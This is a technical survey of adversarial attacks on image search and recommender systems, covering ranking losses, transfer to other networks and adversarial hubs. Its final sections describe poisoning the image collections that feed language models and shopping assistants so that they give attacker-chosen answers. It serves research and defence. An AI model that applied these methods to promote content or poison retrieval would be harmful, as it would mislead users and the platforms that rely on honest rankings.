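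The ranking attack outperformed the class-score attack on every model, by margins ranging from 6 points on the VGG-16 models to 45 on one of the ResNet-101 models. A comparison on only one network could therefore greatly understate or overstate how much the choice of loss matters. The labels came from the victim's embeddings, which Li and colleagues expected to help the class-score attack. An attacker without access to the victim would have to use other labels.

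Li and colleagues also computed perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training classifiers, and applied them to retrieval models of the same architecture:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Loss of retrieval score, AlexNet GeM | Loss of retrieval score, VGG-16 GeM |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | 5.53% | 1.66% |
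| Retrieval models of other architectures | 14.29 to 16.30% | 10.78 to 22.35% |
| Same architecture, trained on ImageNet | 32.98% | 28.85% |
| The victim itself (white-box) | 56.88% | 63.72% |

An ImageNet network was a better surrogate than a retrieval model with a different architecture, even though the retrieval model had been trained on the same landmark task as the victim. The result for random weights shows that a shared architecture is not enough for perturbations to transfer. But the victims were themselves ImageNet networks that developers had adapted to landmarks, so surrogate and victim were closely related. Li and colleagues also do not specify whether they attacked the ImageNet class scores or the features in this test. The test is good evidence that perturbations still work after developers adapt a public network, but weak evidence about unrelated classifiers.

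In the de-identification test by Rosberg and colleagues, the ImageNet classifier was less closely related to the victim model, and attacks computed on it succeeded at most about a fifth as often as those computed on the best face recognition surrogate.

Developers often build search systems on a public encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings for many uses. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposes AdvEncoder, an attack that exploits this practice. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know which images the system will search or what data the encoder learned from. A generator produces one universal perturbation that pushes embeddings away from their clean positions and alters the fine texture of the images.

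With a budget of 10, the perturbation lowered mAP over the first ten results on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, from 63–81% to 22–25% across six encoders. STL10 has ten classes, so a randomly chosen result is correct about 10% of the time. On a set of traffic signs, mAP fell from 84–94% to 31–46%. In further tests with encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the first result on STL10 was correct for at least 99% of clean queries but only 8–13% of perturbed ones, which is about chance.

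The perturbation therefore works on images and classes that the attacker has not seen, but the attacker still uses the same encoder as the victim. To compare AdvEncoder with earlier universal attacks, some of which needed class scores, Zhou, Hu and colleagues added a classification layer to the encoder. The original universal perturbation method, which pushes images across class boundaries, succeeded on 42 to 49% of images, and AdvEncoder succeeded on 53 to 62%. However, attacking features did not always work better, as one variant of PAP, another feature attack, did worse than the original method on five of the six encoders. This comparison measured classification errors, and the retrieval tests did not include any attack that uses class scores.

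The most recent evidence comes from re-identification and favours class-score attacks more than the 2018 experiments did. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, use an ordinary classification loss with the network's predicted labels, but change how the attacker searches for a perturbation. They look for one whose loss stays high when the image changes slightly, on the theory that it depends less on peculiarities of the surrogate. In each round, the attack works roughly as follows:

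1. Compute the gradient of the loss at several random points near the current image.
2. Subtract a running average of earlier gradients from the current gradient. The difference is the residual.
3. Move a short distance against the residual and compute the gradient again there.
4. Combine the gradients from steps 1 and 3, average over the random points, and use the result to update the image.

Peng and colleagues computed perturbed Market-1501 queries on a ResNet-50 and tested them on re-identification models with four other architectures. Their general settings are a budget of 16 and ten rounds. The table compares their method with an older attack that uses momentum, meaning that each step also carries over part of the previous steps:

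| Victim model | Clean rank-1 | After momentum attack | After residual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 89.22% | 32.01% | 15.30% |
| ConvNeXt | 89.88% | 43.38% | 24.14% |
| Swin Transformer | 92.43% | 54.66% | 35.31% |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 91.54% | 51.22% | 31.03% |
| Average | 90.77% | 45.32% | 26.45% |

The residual attack was only slightly better than the best earlier method, which left an average rank-1 accuracy of 27.03%. But its gain over the momentum attack shows how much a better search can improve transfer without a feature loss. On DenseNet-121, it left a rank-1 accuracy of 15.30%, 17 points lower than the momentum attack did. This is not far from the 10.24% that Zheng and colleagues' feature attack left on their own DenseNet-121, although the two experiments used separately trained networks and probably different numbers of rounds.

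Peng and colleagues don't specify how they trained the ResNet-50. It was probably a re-identification model trained on Market-1501. If so, it was trained on images of the same people as the victim models, and this is not a test of an independent classifier either. They also didn't try their search method with a feature loss, which would show whether attacking features still has an advantage when both attacks use a modern search.

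## Attack objectives that reorder a ranked list

A feature attack pushes the query's embedding away from its matches, but the attacker does not choose which images replace them. A seller on a shopping site may want something more specific, such as moving one product to the top of the results or pushing a competitor's product down. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defines losses for these aims and measures whether the resulting perturbations transfer.

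### From a wish about ranks to a loss

The attacker can perturb either a stored image (a candidate attack) or the image submitted as a query (a query attack). A seller can carry out a candidate attack by perturbing their own product photograph. A query attack suits someone who can alter the submitted image on its way to the search engine.

PGD cannot work on a rank directly. A rank is a whole number that stays the same under most small movements of an embedding, so it gives no useful gradient. To raise a candidate c for a query q, Zhou and colleagues replace the rank with distances:

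1. Write the wish as inequalities. The candidate ranks first if d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every other gallery image x, where d is the distance between two embeddings.
2. Turn each inequality into a penalty, max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)). This is a hinge loss, which is zero when the inequality holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails.
3. Add up the penalties for all gallery images and for all the queries the attacker has chosen.
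4. Use PGD to lower the sum.

Each penalty is a triplet loss without the margin, where the attacker chooses the image that serves as the positive. In the table, r is the perturbation, X the gallery, Q the chosen queries, C the chosen candidates, and [z]₊ means max(0, z).

| Goal | Perturbed image | Loss to minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate | Candidate | Σ over q in Q, x in X of [d(q, c + r) − d(q, x)]₊ |
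| Lower a candidate | Candidate | Σ over q in Q, x in X of [d(q, x) − d(q, c + r)]₊ |
| Raise candidates | Query | Σ over c in C, x in X of [d(q + r, c) − d(q + r, x)]₊ |
| Lower candidates | Query | Σ over c in C, x in X of [d(q + r, x) − d(q + r, c)]₊ |

Suppose that a gallery holds three images, at 20, 50 and 90 degrees from the query. For embeddings of length 1, an angle θ corresponds to a distance of 2 sin(θ/2), so the distances are 0.347, 0.845 and 1.414. An attacker who wants the image at 90 degrees to rank first starts with a loss of

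(1.414 − 0.347) + (1.414 − 0.845) = 1.636

If a perturbation moves this image to 40 degrees, its distance falls to 0.684. It now ranks second, and the loss is 0.684 − 0.347 = 0.337. The other penalty is zero because the image already ranks above the one at 50 degrees. Once the image is less than 20 degrees from the query, the whole loss is zero and PGD can't reduce it further.

A simpler loss is the distance between candidate and query, which an attacker can compute without knowing the gallery. Zhou and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digit images, with a perturbation budget of 77. For one chosen query, it raised random candidates from the 50th percentile to 3.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for the hinge losses. For ten queries, the figures were 22.2% and 17.9%. An attacker who does not know the gallery can therefore raise a candidate for a single query almost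 as far as one who does.

### Keeping the query's other results in place

A candidate attack moves one image and keeps the others in order, whereas a query attack changes the query's distance to every image. If the attacker in the example moves the query to 60 degrees instead of moving the candidate, the image at 90 degrees also reaches second place, but the true match drops from first to last. A user who searches for a lamp and gets shelves and toasters will notice that something is wrong.

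Zhou and colleagues therefore add a semantics-preserving term to the query attacks. They take the query's five best results other than the chosen candidates, apply the raising loss to them, and multiply it by a weight ξ:

total loss = loss for the chosen candidates + ξ × raising loss for the five other results

The next table shows how much this term weakens the attack on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 77. Each figure is an average rank percentile. The attacker tries either to raise the rank of a random candidate, which starts at 50%, or to lower the rank of a top result, which starts at 0.5%.

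| Weight ξ | Raised candidate | Five other results | Lowered candidate | Five other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Without the term, lowering one image to 94.1% also lowers the other five to 89.4%, so the attack mostly moves the query to a different part of the embedding space. Lowering one image without moving its neighbours is much harder, because they are all close to the query for the same reasons. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues give the term a weight of 1 for raising and 100 for lowering.

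In their 2021 extension, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with one that grows exponentially as the other results drop in the ranking. On Stanford Online Products, with a budget of 8, a query attack lowered a top result to 99.1% without the term that preserves the other results, but only to 19.0% with it. A larger budget can weaken the attack. On CARS196, a set of car photographs, the lowered image reached 10.0% at a budget of 2 but only 3.8% at a budget of 8. Zhou and colleagues explain that a larger perturbation easily disturbs the other results, and PGD's updates then go toward restoring them.

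### White-box results and the number of chosen queries

The 2020 experiments test candidate attacks with one to ten chosen queries and query attacks with one to ten chosen candidates. The perturbation budget is 77 on MNIST (30% of the pixel range) and about 2.6 on Stanford Online Products (1%).

| Dataset and attack | Before | 1 chosen | 2 chosen | 5 chosen | 10 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
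| MNIST, raise by candidate | 50% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| MNIST, lower by candidate | 2.1% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, raise by query | 50% | 6.3% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| MNIST, lower by query | 0.5% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Products, raise by candidate | 50% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Products, lower by candidate | 1.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Products, raise by query | 50% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% | 25.8% |
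| Products, lower by query | 0.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% |

On the product photographs, a 1% change to the pixels moves a random candidate from the middle of the list almost to the top, with an average rank that rounds to 0.0%. The standard test set has about 60,500 images, so this average is within roughly the first 30 positions. On MNIST, the same change only raises the candidate to 44.6%.

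Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because networks trained on difficult datasets separate their classes less well, and because larger pictures give the attacker more pixel values to change. The network receives 150,528 values for a product photograph and 784 for an MNIST digit.

The near-total success of a 1% change also depended partly on the earlier model. In the 2021 extension, which used a new ResNet-18 trained on the same products, a candidate attack with a budget of 2 lowered an image to 55.7%, and reaching 99.3% required a budget of 8.

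Raising an image's rank gets harder with more queries because the attacker draws them at random, and an embedding cannot be close to two queries that are far from each other. Adding queries hardly weakens a candidate attack that lowers an image's rank, since Zhou and colleagues take those queries from the 1% of images closest to the candidate. These queries lie close together, so one movement takes the candidate away from all of them. A seller who wants an image to appear in many unrelated searches faces the harder task of raising its rank for queries that are far apart.

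### Mis-ranking and relative order

Some attackers do not care which image ends up where, as long as the results are wrong. The ranking loss that Wang and colleagues use in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* serves this goal. For a perturbed picture with embedding u, it is

L = max(0, maxₙ ‖u − f(n)‖² − minₚ ‖u − f(p)‖² + Δ)

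Here n runs over the pictures of other people in the training batch, p runs over the other pictures of the same person, and Δ is a margin. This is the batch-hard triplet loss with the two groups swapped. It reaches zero only when the most distant picture of another person is closer than the closest true match by at least Δ, so that all pictures of other people in the batch rank ahead of all true matches.

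In the three-image example, the squared distance from the query is 2 for the most distant stranger and 0.12 for the true match, so the loss without a margin is 1.88. After the query moves to 60 degrees, those squared distances are 0.27 and 0.47, and the loss is zero. The raising loss stays above zero after the same movement because the image at 90 degrees still ranks second.

To compute the mis-ranking loss, an attacker needs identity labels for the images used but does not have to choose a candidate. In the white-box tests of the 2021 extension, a simplified version with a budget of 8 cut recall at 1 from 62.9% to 0.0% on Stanford Online Products and from 53.9% to 0.0% on CUB-200-2011.

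Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, consider an attacker who wants the same products to stay near the top but in a different order. A competitor could post altered photographs of a best-selling product, so that anyone who searches with one of them sees two rival products first. If the attacker wants candidates c₁ to c₅ in that order, the wish is a chain of inequalities:

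d(q + r, c₁) < d(q + r, c₂) < d(q + r, c₃) < d(q + r, c₄) < d(q + r, c₅)

A chain of k candidates contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or ten for five candidates. The relative-order loss sums one hinge penalty per pair and adds a weighted raising loss that keeps all five candidates near the top. Some orders are impossible because of where the candidates' embeddings lie. If three embeddings lie on a straight line, for example, no query can be farthest from the middle one.

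Zhou and colleagues therefore measure partial success with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the requested order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect result and averages 0 before the attack. With a budget of 8 on Stanford Online Products, τ reached 0.476 for five candidates, so about 74% of the pairs were in the requested order, and the candidates' average position fell only from 3 to about 5. Without the raising loss, τ rose to 0.975, but the average position fell to about 2,300, too far down the list for any customer to see.

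### Transfer to a network with another architecture

For the transfer test, Zhou and colleagues trained two small networks, LeNet and C2F1, and the much deeper ResNet-18 on MNIST. They computed perturbations for one chosen query or candidate on each network and submitted the perturbed images to the others. The test presumably used a budget of 77, because its white-box candidate-attack figures for C2F1 match those for that budget. The next table gives the average rank percentile after the attack. It covers all three surrogates for attacks that raise a rank and the two small ones for attacks that lower it.

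| Attack | Surrogate | On LeNet | On C2F1 | On ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by candidate, from 50% | LeNet | 16.6% (white-box) | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| | C2F1 | 28.6% | 2.1% (white-box) | 31.3% |
| | ResNet-18 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% (white-box) |
| Lower by candidate, from 2.1–2.5% | LeNet | 63.7% (white-box) | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| | C2F1 | 9.1% | 93.9% (white-box) | 9.3% |
| Raise by query, from 50% | LeNet | 20.5% (white-box) | 43.0% | 45.8% |
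| | C2F1 | 43.5% | 6.3% (white-box) | 45.4% |
| | ResNet-18 | 41.4% | 40.4% | 14.1% (white-box) |
| Lower by query, from 0.5% | LeNet | 7.0% (white-box) | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| | C2F1 | 1.0% | 6.0% (white-box) | 1.9% |

All the transferred perturbations move the candidate in the intended direction, but none comes close to the white-box result. An attacker with full access to ResNet-18 raises a random candidate to a rank of 2.2%, or about position 220 of 10,000, while a perturbation computed on C2F1 raises it only to 31.3% on the same network, or about position 3,130.

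Attacks that lower an image's rank transfer even less well than attacks that raise it. Between LeNet and C2F1, a candidate attack keeps 31% of its white-box effect when raising an image and 9% when lowering one. The query attacks are weaker in the white-box setting because of the semantics-preserving term, and after transfer they leave random candidates at 40% or worse.

A different architecture explains only part of the loss. Zhou and colleagues also trained three copies of C2F1 from different starting weights. Candidate attacks computed on one copy raised images to between 22.6 and 27.9% on the others, compared with 2.1 to 2.7% in the white-box case. About half of the effect therefore disappears when the victim is trained separately, even with the same design and training images. Adversarially trained copies resisted more, leaving the candidate at 44 to 45%.

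Fashion-MNIST, the set of small clothing pictures, is more difficult for a search network than MNIST. In white-box tests its networks were also easier to attack, with C2F1 raising a candidate to 1.3%. Transfer was nevertheless weaker:

| Goal and perturbed image | Before | Transferred, MNIST | Transferred, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by candidate | 50% | 24.4–35.1% | 34.3–44.3% |
| Raise by query | 50% | 40.4–45.8% | 44.8–49.3% |

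A network that is easy to fool with a white-box attack may still resist a transferred one, so the white-box results on product photographs don't show that perturbations would transfer well between product search networks.

The relative-order attack did not transfer in Zhou and colleagues' test. They trained two copies each of LeNet, C2F1 and ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST and set a random order of five candidates as the attack's target. Perturbations computed on one copy of C2F1 reached a τ of 0.412 on that copy and between 0.003 and 0.020 on the other five networks. Zhou and colleagues believe that the networks learn distinct embedding spaces, which makes it hard to enforce an exact order without knowing the victim model.

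That explanation is plausible, since the order of five similar products depends on small differences in distance. But this test used a budget of 4, while the candidate and query attacks apparently used 77. Even a white-box candidate attack on Fashion-MNIST only raises an image to 36.6% from the top of the ranking at a budget of 2.6, and to 19.7% at 7.7, and it might have little effect on another network. A fair comparison of the attack goals would need equal budgets.

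Zhou and colleagues used repeated searches instead of transfer to reorder results in commercial search engines. They changed the picture slightly, observed the first 50 results, and estimated from many such trials which changes improved the order. Against Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, with a perturbation budget of 8 and 100 searches per attack, the average τ was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. These results show that an attacker can reorder results without access to the network if they can search many times with slightly different pictures.

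### One perturbation for many images

To find a universal perturbation that raises candidates in the ranking, Zhou and colleagues summed the raising losses of many images and ran PGD on a single pattern r, which they added to every image. They used 5% of the MNIST test images to compute the pattern and another 5% to check whether it works on unseen images. They left out the semantics-preserving term to make the attack easier.

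| Goal and perturbed image | Separate perturbation for each image | Universal, images used to compute it | Universal, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by candidate | 50% → 2.1% | 50% → 18.1% | 50% → 18.5% |
| Lower by candidate | 2.1% → 93.9% | 0.6% → 9.5% | 0.7% → 9.4% |
| Raise by query | 50% → 0.2% | 50% → 20.5% | 50% → 21.0% |
| Lower by query | 0.5% → 94.1% | 2.1% → 7.6% | 2.2% → 7.4% |

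The pattern is almost as effective on unseen images as on those used to create it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the similarity of MNIST images within each class. Using one pattern for all images, instead of a separate perturbation for each, makes the attack much less effective, especially when the goal is to lower a candidate's rank.

The attack's effect depends greatly on how the network learned its embedding. The network in the table uses cosine distance and the triplet loss. Zhou and colleagues also trained one with Euclidean distance and a contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images instead of triplets. On that network, a universal candidate attack moved unseen digits down the ranking from 2.0% to 79.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, such attacks moved unseen images down to between 69.9% and 84.9% on three networks with different combinations of loss and distance. In all these tests,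 the attacker computed the pattern on the victim network itself, so the results don't show how well the pattern would work on other networks.

### What the digit experiments can support

MNIST has only ten classes, all of which appear in both training and testing, so the transfer test is closed-set, unlike most product search. The three networks were also trained on the same images, which should favour transfer. A random-noise control would be useful with a perturbation budget as large as 77.

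The classes also affect what the percentiles mean. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 pictures of each digit, and a good network ranks nearly all pictures of the query's digit first. A lowered candidate at 9.3% is at about position 930, still within the range of its own digit. A raised candidate at 31.3% is well outside the range of the query's digit. However, both figures are averages, and the second could combine a few candidates that reached the top with many that hardly moved.

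The MNIST results are good evidence that ranking perturbations transfer to separately trained networks to some degree. They do not suggest that a seller could use a small network at home to put a product on the first page of an unfamiliar search engine. Even with very large perturbations and shared training data, the average candidate still ranked thousands of places too low.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) includes a later test of an attack on image-to-image search over the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 in the commercial database Pinecone. The attacker computed the promoted images using openly available embedding networks. Transfer was much weaker when the surrogate's architecture was dissimilar to the victim's. The attack aimed to promote an image for queries not known in advance, so the test does not directly repeat the MNIST experiment with photographs.

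## Promoting an inserted image for queries not known in advance

A candidate attack raises an image's rank for queries that the attacker chose beforehand. Someone who uploads a picture to a shop or photo library usually doesn't know the queries, because strangers will make them later. The attacker can at best collect a sample of likely queries and hope that the image also ranks higher for similar ones.

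If the attack targets a known list of queries, a tester can check the same queries that the attacker used. Testing an attack on future queries requires counting how many new queries return the image, since an image tuned to a hundred queries might not be returned for the next one.

### Why an image near the centre of the queries becomes a hub

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of a dense region. Most points in such a space are about equally far from one another, so a point slightly nearer to the centre is slightly closer to nearly all of them, which can be enough to rank it above the others in many searches.

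An attacker can create a hub by maximizing an image's average similarity to the sampled queries. Let q₁ to qₙ be the embeddings of the queries and u the embedding of the inserted image, all scaled to length 1, and let c be the mean of the query embeddings. Then

average similarity = (1/n) Σ u · qᵢ = u · c = ‖c‖ cos(u, c)

The perturbation cannot change the mean query embedding c, so the attacker only has to turn the image's embedding towards it. PGD can do this with c as its single target, however many queries were averaged. The length ‖c‖ is the highest average similarity to the queries that any image can reach. It is 1 if all the queries are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

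Suppose that there are three queries at right angles to one another, and that the correct image for each has a similarity of 0.5 to it. The length of c is then 0.577. The table shows four possible positions for the inserted image:

| Embedding of inserted image | Similarity to the three queries | Average | Searches in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first query | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
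| Near the first query | 0.9, 0.3, 0.316 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Between two queries | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.467 | 2 |
| At the centre | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 0.577 | 3 |

The image at the centre ranks first in every search without being very similar to any query. The middle rows show that an image with a higher average similarity does not always rank first in more searches. The ranking also depends on how similar the correct images are to their queries. If that similarity were 0.7, the central image would not rank first in any search.

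### One image for thousands of unseen queries

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues use this objective to attack searches for photographs by text description. The gallery held 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO dataset, and 25,000 captions served as queries. The attacker took 100 random captions, computed their centre and perturbed an arbitrary photograph with a budget of 16. Zhang and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each encoder.

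When the attacker had full access to the encoder, ImageBind, the inserted photograph ranked first for 85.1% of the queries (more than 21,000) and in the top ten for 99.0%. The strongest natural hub in the gallery ranked first for only 102 queries. The share of queries with a correct first result fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with a correct result in the top five fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%, because one inserted image pushes each of the others down by at most one place.

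The attack works so well because a caption is, on average, less similar to its own photograph (0.311) than to the mean of all the captions (0.454). The perturbation raised the inserted photograph's average similarity to the captions to 0.392, below that of the mean but above that of a typical correct match. Targeting the most central actual caption instead of the mean worked much less well, and the image ranked first for only 11.8% of queries. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the share of first places from 62.8% to 85.1%, but larger budgets added little (90.5% at 32 and 91.5% at 64).

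Searching with a photograph is harder to exploit. In ImageBind, two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random photograph and a caption. When the query is a photograph, an inserted photograph must therefore outrank images that are already much more similar to the query. On the bird pictures of CUB-200-2011, the inserted photograph ranked first for 5.5% of queries and in the top ten for 87.7%. The small gallery raises the second figure, since a random image would reach the top ten of its 200 images 5% of the time.

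The attacker's sample also has to resemble the real searches. Zhang and colleagues computed hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on the MS COCO queries. Hubs made from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of the queries, compared with 10.6% for descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for descriptions of birds.

Attackers can also target a single subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped queries into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings, and an image aimed at the centre of one cluster ranked first for all of that cluster's queries and for 8.6% of unrelated ones. An image aimed at queries that merely shared a word, such as "car", ranked first for only 28.6% of them, presumably because such queries are spread more widely and have a shorter mean vector. The attacker computed these concept hubs from the targeted queries themselves, so those rates apply to known queries. Cluster hubs computed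 from another dataset's queries still ranked first for 71.6 to 96.7% of the MS COCO queries in the same cluster.

### Transfer to encoders the attacker does not hold

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the victim's encoder. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks without it, treating each of four encoders in turn as the victim and computing the hub on the other three together as surrogates. They also tried an attack without surrogates, which submits up to 100,000 trial inputs to the victim's encoder and keeps the changes that improve the similarity.

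| Victim encoder | First place, white-box | First place, transferred | Median position, transferred | First place, trial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 1 | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 1 | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 597 | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 764 | 5.0% |

The two successes don't show that the attack transfers between unrelated networks. ImageBind extends the OpenCLIP vision transformer and preserves its core image encoder, so whenever either was the victim, the surrogates included a closely related model. For the other two victims, the hub still moved from an expected position of 2,500 to between 600 and 800, a rank percentile of 12 to 15%. This is much better than chance but of no use to a seller. The OpenCLIP ResNet-50 was the hardest victim to reach by transfer, although it was the easiest in the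 white-box test.

The test on the Pinecone database comes closer to a real attack. Pinecone's image search used its own variant of CLIP, while the attacker had only a public OpenCLIP vision transformer. On the 200 bird pictures, the inserted image ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. When the attacker had the victim's encoder, the top-five rate was around 60% for both OpenCLIP networks. Roughly half of the effect transferred to a related but unseen encoder, though the gallery was very small.

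### Promoting products in recommender systems

A recommender system ranks products for a person who may not have searched for anything. Some systems use product photographs to do this, especially for new items that nobody has bought yet. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested whether a merchant can promote an item in such a system by perturbing its photograph.

In one common design, the score of a product for a user is the dot product of a vector for the user's tastes and the embedding of the photograph. The user's vector takes the place of the query, and an attacker who wants to reach everybody faces the same problem as someone making a hub. Liu and Larson compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

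- An insider knows all the user vectors and maximizes the product's score over all users.
- An expert has only the network that computes the embeddings, and moves the photograph's embedding towards that of a popular product.
- A merchant with no network pastes a picture of a popular product into the photograph, for instance by showing shoes next to a well-known pair of jeans.

Liu and Larson used data from Amazon's men's clothing section and the second-hand site Tradesy, each with about 34,000 users, and a perturbation budget of 32. For each user, an ordinary recommender chose 1,000 products. They added the new product to these, and a second, image-based recommender ranked the list. Averaged over three image-based recommenders, an unaltered new product reached the top five for 35 users, and the insider's version did so for more than 20,000.

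The less informed attackers had smaller gains. On the Amazon data, the pasted picture reached the top five for 582 users of the DVBPR recommender. It raised the average score by 4.82, about the same as the expert's pixel noise (4.80), while the insider raised it by 13.54. On VBPR, another recommender, the noise worked better, raising the average score by 3.16 compared with 0.88 for the pasted picture. The choice of popular product also mattered. On Tradesy, the most frequently bought item was a grey coat that rarely ranked high, so moving a photograph towards it could not help much.

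These tests overstate what a merchant could do on an unfamiliar platform. The new product was included among the 1,000 candidates without having to qualify, and the expert had the victim's own image network, so the perturbation never had to transfer. *Towards Robust Recommenders* (2020) describes attacks that approximate the gradient when the attacker has fewer resources, and reports success even where images play a minor part in the ranking. A perturbation aimed at a classifier changes a product's predicted category, which does not directly change its rank, as *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) points out.

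### Image collections that supply a language model

Since 2025, much of the work on inserted images has focused on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection and passes the best results to a language model. Some of these attacks use optimized pixel noise to make an irrelevant image rank high. Others visibly edit an image that is already relevant and only need it to keep its rank.

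Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, take the first approach. They start from images unrelated to the question and insert them into a collection of 481,782 records, each consisting of an image and a text. The attacker moves the image either towards one known query or towards the centre of a category of queries. There is no fixed limit per pixel, but additional losses keep the image looking natural, and the typical change is about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale. With full access to the retrieval network, an inserted image ranked first at these rates:

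| Retrieval network | Aimed at one known query | Aimed at the centre of a category |
|---|---|---|
| UniIR | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| CLIP | 81.1% | 35.2% |

Unaltered images and images with random noise never reached the top three, so the optimization caused the effect. The second column is weaker evidence about future queries than it appears, because Ju and colleagues seem to have computed the centres from a pool that included the test queries. The images largely failed to transfer. On a retrieval network other than the one used to compute them, an inserted image reached the top three for only 3% of queries.

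*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. For each known question, the attacker finds a relevant photograph and has an image-editing model change the detail that answers it, such as the number of toes on a rooster. The attack needs no access to the retrieval network. In collections of 30,000 images, the edited image ranked first in 67 to 88% of searches across three networks that compare text with images directly. It ranks high because it still shows a rooster, and the edit does nothing to raise it, so this is not transfer in the usual sense. The pasted jeans in Liu and Larson's test are also a visible edit, but they do change the embedding in the attacker's favour.

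In tests by Liang and colleagues, the language model gave the attacker's answer about 70% of the time when the inserted image was retrieved.

*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) again uses pixel noise and queries that the attacker has to guess. It attacks a simulated shopping assistant that stores users' pictures and retrieves some of them when it later plans a purchase. The attacker perturbs an uploaded picture with a budget of 8, using 100 sampled queries that combine product descriptions, paraphrases written by a language model and related searches from a log. An attack succeeds if the assistant recommends the attacker's product and checks attribute the recommendation to the stored picture. Retrieval is necessary but not sufficient for this, so the success rate is not a retrieval rate.

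The attack succeeded 82.3% of the time when the sampled queries matched the later ones, and 61.2% of the time when only 30% overlapped. Images transferred between three CLIP-type encoders succeeded 65.7 to 71.2% of the time, compared with 79.8 to 82.3% in the white-box case.

Qian also compared transfer with attacks that repeatedly test altered pictures against the victim:

| Attack | Trial queries | Success | Time |
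|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from several encoders | 0 | 71.3% | 2 minutes |
| Trials that reveal the similarity score | 1,000 | 58.3% | 45 minutes |
| Trials that reveal the similarity score | 5,000 | 64.7% | 219 minutes |
| Trials that reveal only whether the picture was retrieved | 10,000 | 51.8% | 486 minutes |

An attacker with good surrogates thus did better without contacting the victim. This result depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim, which Qian does not specify for this comparison. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, sending trial inputs to the victim worked better than transfer on the two encoders that had no closely related model among the surrogates.

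The gap between 3% in Ju and colleagues' test and roughly 70% in Qian's is harder to explain, because both used CLIP-type encoders. Part of it probably comes from how much competition the inserted images faced. The shopping assistant in Qian's test retrieves five pictures at a time from a user's memory, whereas Ju and colleagues' images had to reach the top three among almost half a million records, each with a text that the attacker did not control. Qian also reports that the attack appears to weaken as the memory grows, so the 3% figure is the better guide to large shared collections.

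### Collection size, automatic captions and re-ranking

A larger collection is more likely to contain an image that outranks the inserted one. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of size by adding their edited photographs to collections of everyday pictures from MS COCO. The ranges show how often the edited image ranked first with different captioning models or retrieval networks:

| Images in the collection | Search by automatic caption | Search by image embedding |
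|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.1–92.8% | 88.7–94.6% |
| 10,000 | 65.1–85.2% | 74.6–88.6% |
| 30,000 | 57.2–79.8% | 66.8–84.1% |

The decline would probably be steeper in practice, because the added pictures were general scenes, and a question about a rare bird had few other pictures of that bird to compete with the edited one. A large collection does not by itself stop a white-box attack on a known query; one such attack reached 98.1% in a collection of 481,782 records.

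Many systems caption new images automatically, and how this affects an attack depends on how the search uses the captions. If the search compares only captions with the query, pixel noise that leaves the caption unchanged does not promote the image. A visible edit to a small detail keeps its advantage because the caption usually describes the main subject, but the success rate in the largest collection varied from 57.2 to 79.8% with the captioning model.

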